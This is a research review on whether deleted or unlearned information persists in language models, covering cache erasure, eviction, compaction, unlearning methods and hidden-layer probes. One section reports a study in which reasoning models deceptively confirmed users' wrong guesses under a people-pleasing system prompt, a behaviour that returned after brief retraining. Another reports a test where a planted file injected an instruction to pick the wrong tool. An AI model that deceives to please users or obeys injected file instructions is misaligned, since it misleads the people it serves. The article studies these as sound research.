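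One method deleted the span's cache entries and shifted the suffix's positions to close the gap. Another left the cache alone and told the model to ignore the sentence. Two partial repairs recomputed 15% of the suffix, either straight after the span or near the end. The method that Li and colleagues propose, KVEraser, replaces the span's keys and values with learned ones and leaves the rest of the cache unchanged. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with processing times in seconds:

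| Method | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Correct, 32,000 tokens | Time, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | 100% | 100% | 664 |
| Delete and shift | 0% | 3% | 80 |
| Instruction to ignore | 5% | 51% | 33 |
| Repair after the span | 22% | 29% | 153 |
| Repair near the end | 26% | 27% | 221 |
| KVEraser | 100% | 100% | 32 |

KVEraser was also nearly perfect in Qwen3-8B, the study's main model. In longer texts, the instruction worked less well in Qwen but better in Llama.

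Deleting and shifting almost always failed, though the wrong answers usually didn't include the deleted number. Qwen3-8B typically gave the correct number plus others that appeared in neither sentence. After the shift, the cache differs from a fully recomputed one only in the suffix's states, so those states must cause the errors. They may still indicate that the key had more than one number, but not what the deleted number was. When instructed to ignore the sentence instead, Qwen3-8B gave both numbers more often as the texts got longer. The instruction quoted the sentence in full, so it repeated the unwanted number shortly before the model answered.

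Other tests show more directly that a deleted passage can still influence answers. Li and colleagues took 822 questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly from long documents but got wrong after they inserted a misleading passage. When they deleted the passage and shifted the suffix, the model still got 329 wrong, and 168 of those answers relied on the deleted passage. In 100 tool-selection tasks, a planted file contained an instruction to choose the wrong tool. The model still chose that tool 53 times after the file's entries were deleted. These rates are higher than would be expected in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only cases in which the inserted text had changed the answer.

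### Right answers from a contaminated cache

KVEraser did better on these tests, but the model still answered 94 of the 822 questions wrong, 46 of them because it relied on the erased passage. It also chose the planted tool 14 times out of 100.

To create the replacement states, a small adapter on the same model reads the prefix's cache and the erased span. It then produces new keys and values for the span's positions. Training adjusts the adapter until the main model, whose own weights stay fixed, responds as it would if the span had never appeared. Li and colleagues describe the intended effect roughly as

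replacement's contribution ≈ clean suffix's contribution − actual suffix's contribution

They offer this as an intuition, since training doesn't enforce it directly. If traces of the span in the suffix add 2 along some direction, the replacement should add −2, much as a later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. The traces themselves stay in the suffix. A different question might make the model attend twice as much to the suffix but no more to the replacement. The traces would then add 4 and the replacement −2, leaving 2.

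Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reused suffix still reflects the erased span. The replacement states could also leak information about the span, because the adapter computes them from it. The tests score answers, so they don't measure how much of the span a probe could recover from the suffix or the replacement states. A perfect score on the number task shows that KVEraser restored the model's behaviour on that task, but the information may still be in the cache.

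*Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026) avoids the problem by changing the architecture. Its model encodes each block of text without attending to any other block, and combines the blocks only when it predicts the next token. Deleting a block leaves the same memory as if the model had never encoded it, except that later blocks keep their original numbering.

In models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the new design's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was between 4.7% lower and 2.8% higher than that of a transformer of the same size with the same position encoding. Transformers with the rotary encoding common in current models did 7.4–8.5% better than the new design. Exact deletion applies only to the chosen block. If the model has since written "here is a gluten-free recipe", that text is in another block and remains.

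### Evicting entries to save memory

Software that runs language models also deletes cache entries to limit the cache's size, which grows with every token. Eviction methods drop the entries that seem least useful. *BellowsKV* (2026) describes one method that keeps the tokens that have received the most attention and another that favours tokens that recent queries attend to. Nearly all later methods also protect the first few tokens and the most recent ones.

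Once a layer drops an entry, later queries in that layer can't read it. But these methods choose which entries to drop separately for each layer, so a token can lose its entry in one layer and keep it in another. They also leave the later tokens' states unchanged, so the deleted passage can still influence the output through them.

Eviction is a poor way to remove outdated information because its selection rule is meant to preserve as much of the text's influence as possible. An old value that still draws attention looks important, so the method is likely to keep it. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, also count a token's indirect influence through chains of other tokens. With their method, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 47.5 on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, after half of the entries were removed, compared with 45.4 with the full cache. With 90% removed,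 it still scored 36.9.

Some methods deliberately keep part of what they evict. Merging methods combine dropped entries with ones they keep. *ResKV* (Zhan, Chen and Shang, 2026) instead sorts the dropped tokens into groups and stores each group's average key, average value and size. Each extra entry approximately restores its group's influence on attention. If a group contains only one token, its key and value are stored exactly.

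### Dropping old messages and recomputing

A developer can also remove a message from the conversation's text and have the model process what is left. According to *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a transformer's software must then recompute every cache entry after the deleted span, and may reuse a cached state only if it doesn't depend on the deleted content. Ordinary prompt caching meets this condition because it reuses cached states only for an unchanged beginning of the text. Anthropic's *prompt caching* page for Claude Code, its programming agent, explains that the model remembers nothing between requests, so the program sends the full context every time. After an edit, the remaining text can still contain old information, but the cache is not a separate source of it.

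Anthropic's *Context editing* documentation describes a feature that clears old tool results, such as the contents of a file, once a conversation grows past a set length. The service replaces each result with a placeholder before the prompt reaches Claude, which invalidates the cached version of the prompt. By default, the feature leaves the tool calls that requested the results, and recent Opus, Sonnet and Fable models also keep all their earlier reasoning. Claude may have repeated the cleared information in that reasoning or in its replies. The feature is meant to save space and help the model focus, and developers can't rely on it to delete information completely.

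Consumer chatbots have the same weakness. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows a conversation with Gemini in which the user deletes the messages that mention Paris, but later replies still reveal where the user lives. Limiting the model to recent messages doesn't solve this. In another example, a model was given only the last five messages. Message 1, which contained the user's location, was in its context when it wrote message 4, and message 4 was in its context when it wrote message 8. Message 8 therefore still reflected the location, even though message 1 was no longer in the context.

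Ohrimenko proposes deleting every reply the model wrote with the unwanted message in its context, then every reply that drew on those replies, and so on. In an ordinary chat, the model sees all earlier messages, so this could delete every reply it wrote after the unwanted message. The proposed system therefore shows the model only the earlier messages that seem relevant to each request.

In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested deletion in agents that use tools and write summaries and plans. When they cut only the target information from the cache, the agent still leaked it in 13%, 63% and 93% of sessions on three sets of tasks. They attribute this to the surrounding states, which the model had computed while attending to the target. But the agent had repeated the information in later answers, summaries or plans, so these figures don't show how much of the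 leakage came from those states and how much came from the repeated text. In another comparison, the agent leaked nothing after they removed the source if it had not yet written anything based on that source.

Old information can also affect what an agent does without appearing in its answers. In another test, a user ruled out one of two similar providers and then withdrew that preference. Agents that had never seen the preference avoided the provider in 32% of cases. When the researchers removed the user's original statement but kept the agents' own notes, the agents avoided the provider in 80% of cases. They never stated the withdrawn reason, so searching their output for the deleted words would not have detected its influence.

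Yao and colleagues propose returning the cache to the point just before the information arrived and replaying the session without it. The agent then writes new versions of any summaries and plans that depended on the information. If it arrived at step 8 of 10, the agent replays three steps. Avoidance fell back to 32%. In the main experiments, the method recomputed an average of 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a full restart. But replay can't recover what the user would have said if the information had never arrived. If the user responded to a gluten-free recipe by asking for more like it, that request stays in the session.

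### Replacing the history with a summary

Developers also shorten long conversations through compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* documentation describes a version in which the service drops all messages before the summary and continues the conversation from the summary. Because the model writes the summary after reading the old messages, the summary can repeat an outdated preference or include a conclusion based on it, such as a shopping list without bread.

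OpenAI offers a form of compaction that is harder to check. It carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in an encrypted item that the documentation describes as opaque and not intended for people to interpret. A developer can't inspect this item to find out whether it still contains the old preference. The shortened context can also include items from the original.

After a passage is deleted, the keys and values that the model computed while summarising it can still hold information that the summary's words don't. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MEMENTO*, using models they trained to reason in blocks. The model summarises each block, and the software then deletes the block's cache entries but keeps the summary's. On 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, a Qwen3-8B model trained this way averaged 66.1%. When the researchers recomputed the cache from the same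 summaries without the blocks, accuracy fell to 50.8%.

Each summary had the same wording in both versions, so the cached states must have contributed to the higher score. But the drop may overstate how much information they held. The model was trained only with summary states computed while it could attend to the block, so it may have handled the recomputed ones badly.

Kontonis and colleagues then looked for leftover information directly. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of a reasoning text and trained a probe to read the digits from the keys and values of different summaries. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

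| Summary probed | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Second, written while the passcode was visible | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third, written after its block was gone | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The text of the second summary had nothing to do with the passcode. The digits could reach the third summary only indirectly, through states the model had computed earlier. In Qwen3-8B, the probe correctly identified 10.8% of the digits from an early layer of the third summary and 26.5% from the last layer. We would expect deeper layers to hold more, since attention has had more chances to pass the information along. On the first summary, which came before the passcode, the probe did no better than chance. In a small four-layer model, traces remained up to seven blocks later.

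The experiment shows that cached states can retain unneeded information that someone reading the summary would not find. The trace is weak, though. The probe gets each digit right 26.7% of the time, so if its errors were independent, it would get the whole code right about once in 740 attempts. The experiment also doesn't show that the model used the passcode, which had no bearing on the maths problem.

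Recomputing the cache from the summary's text would prevent this influence, but it takes time and may reduce accuracy, so developers have a reason to keep the old states. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) found that a removed input can still influence a model through retained states, including those of a summary, but only when the input was optimised to persist.

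## Where does knowledge remain after unlearning?

Deleting a passage from the cache doesn't change what a model learned in training. If a developer trained the model on last month's conversations, "this user eats gluten-free" may be in its weights, and every new conversation starts from those weights. To remove it, the developer needs unlearning. The forget set is the material to remove, and the retain set represents what the model should still know.

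### How unlearning methods work

Many methods minimise a sum of two terms:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The retain loss is often the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and α balances it against the forget loss. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, so it makes a text less probable instead of more probable. It has no natural stopping point, because it pushes just as hard on a text that is already extremely improbable. GradDiff combines it with ordinary training on the retain set.

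Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the unwanted answer as one that the model should disprefer. Let r be the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. NPO minimises

−(2/β) log σ(−βr)

where β is a constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The slope of this loss is 2σ(βr). It starts at 1, and with β = 1 it falls to about 0.1 by the time the answer is 20 times less likely than before, so the pressure eases as the answer disappears. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the answer's length. A simpler alternative trains the model to reply that it doesn't know.

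Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the vectors for forget-set text at a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector and keeps those for retain-set text where they were. Later layers then receive scrambled input when the text is about the forbidden subject. Other methods edit selected weights, such as those of one layer or the embeddings (the tokens' initial vectors).

Researchers often test these methods on three benchmarks. TOFU contains questions about invented authors, whom a model can know about only from the researchers' own training. MUSE tests recall of news articles and books. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

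The ideal comparison for an unlearned model is a model trained from scratch on the same data without the forget set. The unlearned model only has to contain as little of the forgotten knowledge as the retrained one, which might still guess or infer some answers. Because training involves chance, *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) uses ten retrained image classifiers as its reference. Retraining a large language model even once is very expensive, and most of the language-model studies below don't use this baseline.

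### Hidden layers that still give the answer

A model can encode an answer in its final hidden vector without producing it. Suppose the vector records the answer along a direction v, and the output matrix maps v to the same number for every token. Moving along v then raises or lowers all the scores equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, scores of 103 and 102 give the same probabilities as 3 and 2. A different matrix applied to the same hidden vector could still recover the answer.

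*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) builds a theorem on this idea. Its two bounds are hard to compare, because one takes the prompt as given and the other doesn't, but the arithmetic shows that the problem is possible. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) deliberately produced the problem in image classifiers by letting unlearning methods change only the last layer, which left every earlier layer exactly as it was. When the classifiers had to forget one of ten classes, their accuracy on that class still fell to practically zero, and their accuracy on the other nine was about the same as when the methods could change the whole network.

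To look for hidden answers in unlearned models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix for each layer. They trained each matrix to produce answers from its layer's vectors on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20%. On TOFU, the matrices recovered more forgotten information from the hidden layers of nearly every unlearned model than the model's own answers contained. On the news part of MUSE, they recovered passages from several layers of models that no longer output those passages. Using the last few layers, they also answered factual questions better than the models did.

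When asked what year a party took place, models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and SAM (a version of NPO designed to resist retraining) answered 2004, 2000 and 2001, respectively. The correct answer was 2005, and a decoder on layer 28, three layers before the end, produced it for all three models. The models that Takashiro and colleagues trained to withhold answers on request also held the right answer until the last layer.

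The results for RMU depend on the test. On WMDP's biology questions, RMU lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, and simple linear probes also recovered little. But the new decoders, which had to write the answer out, recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two. Scrambling a model's ranking of the four options is enough to make it fail a multiple-choice test, but can leave most of the answer in place.

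These models' outputs also still contained some of the material that unlearning was meant to remove. The table gives results for the news articles, where a score of 100 would mean perfect overlap with the true text or the expected keywords.

| Method | Recites text | Answers questions | Best of 64 answers | Recites text after brief retraining | Answers questions after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
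| No unlearning | 56.3 | 63.7 | 96.4 | not tested | not tested |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 53.4 | 93.2 | 73.2 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 41.5 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 47.1 | 92.0 | 78.9 | 52.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 80.6 | 26.8 | 45.3 |

NPO stopped the model from reciting the articles, but the model kept about two-thirds of its score on factual questions, and the best of 64 answers was nearly as good as before unlearning. On TOFU, unlearning lowered the share of correct answers from 26.7% to between 15.6% and 22.4%. The models would therefore still produce some of what the decoders found if someone asked often enough. The recovery after brief retraining is more worrying because it includes text that the models had stopped reciting. The NPO model's recitation score rose from 0.3 to 41.5.

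The decoders may also have learned some answers themselves. TOFU's forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors, so unless the training and test questions covered different authors, a decoder could learn an author's country or genre from one question and use it on another. There are only 100 news questions, which leaves about 20 for testing. Above all, Reisizadeh and colleagues did not run the decoders on a model that had never seen the material, so we don't know how they would score on a model without that knowledge.

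PARS, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly trains decoders on four layers during unlearning and changes the model so that those decoders fail. It resisted brief retraining best, though by less than the paper's text suggests. According to the text, recitation after retraining was 61% lower than with SAM and factual recall 19% lower, but the scores in the paper's table give reductions of 35% and 10%.

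### A mark left by memorised text

A model that can no longer recite a text might still keep a trace of having memorised it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) looked for such a trace in Pythia-70M, a very small model that can recite several software licences. For each memorised passage, they wrote a control passage in the same style, which the model could not recite. They trained a linear probe to separate memorised passages from controls, leaving out one pair each time, and tested it on that pair. To succeed, the probe had to pick up something that memorised passages have in common.

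The probe worked well even after its ability to tell two unmemorised paraphrases apart was subtracted, with an average advantage of 0.32 across the layers. But a network with random weights, which had memorised nothing, showed an advantage of 0.19. The difference was clearer in the deeper layers, where only the trained network still showed an advantage.

Rupa and Andy then applied four unlearning methods. Recall is measured in nats per token, and a drop of one nat means each token is about 2.7 times less likely. The perplexity figures are for other text.

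| Method | Drop in recall | Perplexity | Probe accuracy, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0 | 191 | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 10,199 | 0.929 |
| NPO | 18.99 | 491 | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 285 | 0.857 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 1.05 | 241 | 0.929 |

The probe's accuracy hardly changed, but the table has no clear case of a trace surviving successful unlearning. RMU left recall almost unchanged, while gradient ascent and NPO suppressed it strongly but badly damaged the model. The probe scores are also coarse. With seven memorised passages and seven controls, 13 correct answers out of 14 would give 0.929, and 12 would give 0.857. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels and took the best score from five layers, 5% of the shuffles reached 0.929 or more. Taking the best of five layers sets a stricter standard than a single layer needs, but the result still shows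 that 14 passages provide little evidence.

The model also seems to rely little on the mark when it recites the text. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from layer 4, the probe's advantage there fell from 0.64 to 0.16, while recall fell by at most 0.12 nats per token. A model could therefore lose the text completely and keep the mark. An auditor might use the mark to learn that the model once memorised a passage, which matters for a deletion claim, but couldn't recover the passage from it.

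A second experiment gives stronger evidence, because it includes a model that never memorised the material. Rupa and Andy trained a tiny transformer, with about 800,000 parameters, to complete nine prompts with fixed secrets. They trained another of the same design on the same prompts, but with a new random completion each time, so it had nothing to memorise. They then trained the first model to imitate the second. The first model's probability of producing a secret fell from 0.98 to 0.00003, and it predicted other text as well as before. Yet the probe's best score was 0.922 on this model, compared with 0.661 on the one it imitated.

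The two models behaved almost identically but differed internally, which suggests that the imitator kept traces of its earlier training. Part of the difference could come from the models' different random starting weights. Comparing the imitator with several clean models would settle this.

### Editing early, middle and late layers

A model builds up an answer over many layers, so the effect of an edit should depend on which layer it changes. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They first fine-tuned the model on exam questions in several languages. They then used RMU on one layer at a time to make it forget chemistry while keeping history and law. They used unlearning data in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and tested whether the forgetting spread to four other languages,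 including German.

| Layer edited | Chemistry, English | Chemistry, German | History and law, English | History and law, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 68% | 84% | 58% |
| 2 | 2% | 0% | 63% | 1% |
| 4 | 2% | 0% | 75% | 35% |
| 9 | 2% | 1% | 77% | 49% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 79% | 56% |
| 30 | 86% | 69% | 84% | 58% |

Editing layer 2 removed the chemistry knowledge but also most of what the model could do in German. Editing layer 30 removed nothing. Edits to layers 9 and 16 removed the chemistry knowledge in all seven languages and left most of the rest intact. Li and colleagues' explanation is that early layers in multilingual models handle the features of each language, middle layers represent meaning in a form the languages share, and late layers turn it back into a particular language.

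They also checked whether the middle-layer edits had only hidden the answers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to its intermediate layers, to measure the probability of the correct answer. For English chemistry questions, this probability was 29.4% before unlearning, 1.5% after a middle-layer edit and still 29.4% after the edit to layer 30. By this measure, the middle-layer edits removed the knowledge.

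But the logit lens decodes hidden layers with the model's own output matrix, so it misses any information that this matrix can't decode. Reisizadeh and colleagues found hazardous knowledge in an RMU model by training new matrices, which Li and colleagues did not do. Until someone runs that test on the models edited at layers 9 and 16, calling an answer "removed" means only that the model's own output matrix can no longer decode it.

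The result for layer 30 is ambiguous too, because editing it left the history and law scores unchanged in all seven languages, which suggests that the edit was too weak to change much. The pattern also doesn't hold for every method. When Li and colleagues used SimNPO instead of RMU, editing a very early layer left average accuracy on history and law at 55.3%, close to the 58.6% from editing layer 9. In Qwen-2.5-7B, editing the best layer they found still left average accuracy on chemistry at 15.8%.

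The fine-tuning also complicates the results. Before it, Llama got 12% of the English chemistry questions right, more than the 0–2% it got after unlearning. A model fine-tuned on every subject except chemistry would be a fairer comparison. A model may also store knowledge from fine-tuning differently from knowledge from its original training. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M to memorise a secret, and their probe for naturally memorised text scored at or near chance on it in every layer. TOFU and the news part of MUSE also rely on fine-tuned knowledge, so results on them may not apply to what a model learned from the web.

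### A late correction

In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove a behaviour from two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models without changing their knowledge. The models were QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. When the system prompt told them to please the user, both often confirmed a user's wrong guess, although they answered the same question correctly without that prompt. Tang and Khanna aimed to break the link between the prompt and the false answer.

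One method trained the models to give the same reasoning and answer under pressure as they had given without it. Deceptive answers fell from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the other model.

Tang and Khanna then compared activations for prompts with and without the pressure. At layer 8 of 64, the direction that separated the two kinds of prompt had hardly changed from the original (cosine similarities of 0.88 and 0.95). At layer 56, the average position of the pressured prompts along the original direction had changed sign, from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in the other model. The models still represented the pressure, but something in the later layers reversed its effect.

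A model has to read its system prompt to follow legitimate instructions, so the surviving early direction isn't a failure. The training made the models disregard too much. They kept only 2 of 30 harmless secrets, such as plans for a surprise party, compared with 27 and 28 before training. A revised method had the models mention the pressure in their reasoning before dismissing it, and gave them practice with ordinary system prompts. It removed about as much deception as the original method, and the models kept 28 and 25 secrets.

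The correction was easy to undo, as would be expected if it was added late. After very brief retraining on deceptive answers, the share of answers flagged as deceptive rose from 1.1% to 65.2% in QwQ and from 4.9% to 82.5% in the other model. The revised method was no harder to undo. Further training on honest answers did not bring the deception back.

Some of the relapse may be new learning, because the same retraining made the original models give false answers to 44% and 31% of the questions they had answered honestly. The probes can't show how much of the old tendency survived, because they detect the pressure, and even in the original models Tang and Khanna could barely predict from the activations which questions would get a false answer.

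An auditor can also mistake a reversed signal for complete erasure. Rupa and Andy designed an unlearning method that suppresses the direction their probe uses. When they trained a new probe after unlearning, it misclassified every held-out passage. They count this accuracy of zero as perfect detection, arguing that a probe that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because anyone can flip its answers.

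That conclusion may be too strong. Suppose the method has made memorised passages and controls equal on average, and the remaining differences in three pairs are +2, −1 and −1. If the first pair is left out, the other two average −1, so the probe predicts a negative difference where the true one is +2. If either of the others is left out, the remaining two average +0.5, so the probe predicts a positive difference where the true one is −1. The probe is wrong every time even though the pairs have nothing in common, and reversing its predictions wouldn't help with a new passage. To tell whether information survived, Rupa and Andy would have to test passages that weren't used in the unlearning.

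### Knowledge in the embeddings

Many methods edit the MLPs, where models are thought to retrieve most facts. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that they overlook knowledge in the embeddings. "Hogwarts" and "wand", for instance, may share a component related to Harry Potter before the first layer has done anything. Their method, EMBER, approximates each embedding as a sum of features that it shares with other tokens. It then finds the features typical of a topic and subtracts them:

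new embedding = old embedding − δ × (the topic's features in that embedding)

where δ sets the strength. They tried this on 18 topics. In Llama-3.1-8B it changed at most 174 tokens per topic, about 0.14% of the vocabulary. This alone lowered accuracy on four-option questions about the topic from 84.4% to 45.8%. Random noise of the same size on the same tokens lowered it only to 76.9%, so the choice of direction matters.

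The embeddings made more difference after retraining. Suslik and colleagues combined EMBER with RMU and with CRISP, which trains the model to suppress internal features that respond to the topic. They also combined it with a method of their own that removes similar features from the MLPs. These are the results for Llama, where guessing would give 25%:

| Method | After unlearning | After brief retraining |
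|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| MLP features and EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

The two RMU rows are the most informative because both models scored equally low at first, but the one with its original embeddings regained far more accuracy. In Gemma-2-2B, adding EMBER lowered the regained accuracy from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP.

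The obvious interpretation is that the embeddings had held part of the knowledge, but the edit may instead stop the model from recognising what a question is about. After one such edit, Gemma could still discuss Prince Harry, but it responded to a question about the main character in Harry Potter with a request for more context. The facts might still be in the MLPs, even if the usual words no longer retrieve them. Suslik and colleagues edited only English tokens, and they note that this would not suppress the topic in other languages. Questions in French would therefore be a good test, because correct answers would show that the facts had survived.

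Rupa and Andy's experiments raise the same doubt. In one of their tiny models, setting the embeddings of a secret's characters to zero was the only edit they found that removed both the secret and the internal mark. But because that model reads text one character at a time, the edit also left it unable to recognise those characters anywhere else.

### Models that never saw the material

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain, so they show what internal tests find in a model that is truly ignorant. Gao and colleagues removed whole classes of image, such as aeroplanes, and then trained a linear probe on the last hidden layer to recognise every class, including the forgotten ones. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forgotten images. SalUn gives them random labels and changes only the weights that matter most for them. SCRUB trains the model to disagree with its former self about them. All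 three brought the classifier's own accuracy on the forgotten classes to 5.5% or less, and usually to almost zero. The probe's accuracy on those classes was much higher:

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
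| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.9% |

The retrained models had never seen the missing classes, yet a probe could recognise them with up to 85.2% accuracy. The features a network learns from other images are good enough for a probe to learn to pick out aeroplanes from labelled examples. NegGrad+'s score of 67% on CIFAR-10 is therefore not strong evidence of retention, since the second row shows a higher score for a model with nothing to retain.

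The result was different on Tiny-ImageNet, where there were more classes to forget. The probe reached only 30.4% on the retrained model but 54.7–56.9% on the unlearned ones. This gap of about 25 points is good evidence that the unlearned models kept information specific to the forgotten classes. Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoders need the same comparison with a retrained model before their scores can show how much a language model kept.

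Some methods push the probe's accuracy below its level on a retrained model. Gao and colleagues tied each class's output weights to the average hidden vector for that class, so that a method could no longer hide a class by changing the output weights alone. With this constraint, a method called UNSIR reduced the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, aeroplanes, to 31.2%, compared with 77.4% for a retrained model. The resulting network's hidden vectors therefore distinguished aeroplanes less well than those of a network never trained on them. The network itself still classified 12.9% of the forgotten images correctly.

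Yong and colleagues compared internal representations directly, measuring how closely two networks agree on which images are similar, with 1 meaning complete agreement. On images of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, retrained models scored an average of 0.800 with one another. The original model scored 0.580 with them, and a SCRUB model that got none of these images right scored 0.517, so unlearning had moved it slightly further from the retrained models. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge survived, since a method that scrambles everything would also score low. A method called Amnesiac scored 0.087 while it classified the other images almost as well as before.

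If a retrained model is the ideal, a developer could filter unwanted material out of the training data from the start. For arbitrary facts, this should work better than unlearning, because nobody can work out a user's diet or an invented author's birthplace from general knowledge, and a model that never saw the fact has no trace of it for brief retraining to revive. In Rupa and Andy's experiment, the model with nothing to memorise produced the secrets with negligible probability and had a much lower probe score than the model that imitated it. However, this comparison involves only two tiny networks.

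Filtering is less reliable for a subject that overlaps heavily with related ones. The retrained image classifiers needed only a simple probe and some labelled examples to recognise a class that was absent from their training data, and a language model trained on the rest of chemistry may similarly need little help to learn the missing part. The developer must also recognise the unwanted material before training, including paraphrases and translations. A request to delete a conversation usually arrives after the model has been trained on it, and the developer must then choose between unlearning and retraining.

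## Do the findings about people predict where models retain information?

A developer who has deleted a passage or made a model unlearn a subject can't search the whole model for what is left, because a probe reads only one kind of information at one layer and position. The research on people suggests several places to look first. These suggestions are useful only if they are true of models and an engineer couldn't have worked them out from the transformer's design.

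### Five predictions

The predictions below take claims from the review by Lewis-Peacock and colleagues, which is only about people, and apply them to models.

| Finding about people | Where to look in a model | Result in models | Does the architecture already imply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Removal cuts an item's binding before its content | Old values that have lost their labels | Contradicted | No, it implies the opposite for text in the context |
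| 2. A silent item can still be recoverable | Cached states | Supported | Yes |
| 3. Suppressing an item requires a representation of it | The components that suppress it | Supported for instructions and erasure, untested for unlearning | Yes, for components that respond to their target |
| 4. Early removal is cleaner than late removal | Whatever the model computed before the removal | Supported for deletion from the cache | Yes |
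| 5. Removing part of a mixed set leaves traces or harms the rest | The items that should remain | Supported, but the effect of grouping is untested | Only in part |

**Bindings before contents.** People lose the link between an outdated value and its variable before they lose the value, but models usually keep the link, so an auditor would usually find an outdated "gluten-free" still tied to the user's diet. When Guo and colleagues swapped the keys that tie old values to the variable, they closed about half of the gap between wrong and right answers. The small transformer trained on the two-register task gave an overwritten symbol as soon as the latest one no longer matched. The cache stores each old value with its key, and no later step separates them. Delta-rule layers can cut the link, but most large models that use them also keep a cache. This is the only one of the five predictions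 for which the findings about people and the architecture clearly imply different results, and the models match the architecture.

Cached states can hold information that the visible text doesn't, such as the passcode that a probe partly recovered from later summaries. Engineers can predict this from the order in which a model computes its cache, whereas psychologists still disagree about whether people can hold items in working memory without sustained neural activity. The human research does suggest disturbing the system to see what comes back. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar test. Adding a vector to an unlearned model's activations restored some of the forgotten answers, and random vectors restored much less. In people, a magnetic pulse that carried no information about an item revived it, whereas recovery in this model depended largely on the vector's direction.

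To undo a binding through antilearning, a person would need to have the unwanted item active in mind. Models also appear to represent what they suppress. A forbidden concept is easier to detect in them than an absent one, and the six heads that cancelled an earlier head's output mostly stopped when they could no longer read it. The architecture implies this, because a component can't selectively cancel something it doesn't detect. Unlearning may work differently, because training can use the forget set to change the weights without leaving anything in the model that recognises it. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, even a vector taken from the retain set restored forgotten answers, which suggests that unlearning had shifted the model's activations in a general way, without a separate mechanism for each forgotten fact.

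**Early and late removal.** People can drop a word very effectively if the cue comes before the next word, even a second after the word has disappeared. Removal seems to get harder once other words have followed. Similarly, software can delete the last passage in a cache exactly, but every token after a passage can pick up traces of it, because each token attends to earlier ones. The benefit of acting early applies only to deletion. An early correction that leaves the old text in place may not last, as the repaired keys in Pythia-160M showed.

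A related pattern occurs in weights. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that, averaged over eight unlearning methods, multimodal models forgot pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. A developer can in principle remove fine-tuned knowledge by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning, which loses nothing from pretraining. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge must make the model lose some other knowledge too. People may also be able to reverse a binding exactly only if they do so just after forming it, but the argument about weights doesn't depend on that.

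**Mixed sets.** Changes to a model often damage neighbouring information. Editing an early layer to remove chemistry also removed most of Llama's ability in German, and training models to ignore pressure from the system prompt made them reveal harmless secrets. Facts that share weights or have overlapping keys are hard to change separately, so engineers would expect this damage too. The more specific human finding is that people drop words more easily when the words formed a group from the start than when they were chosen at random. No one has tested whether grouping also makes information easier to remove from a model.

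### What the architecture can't predict

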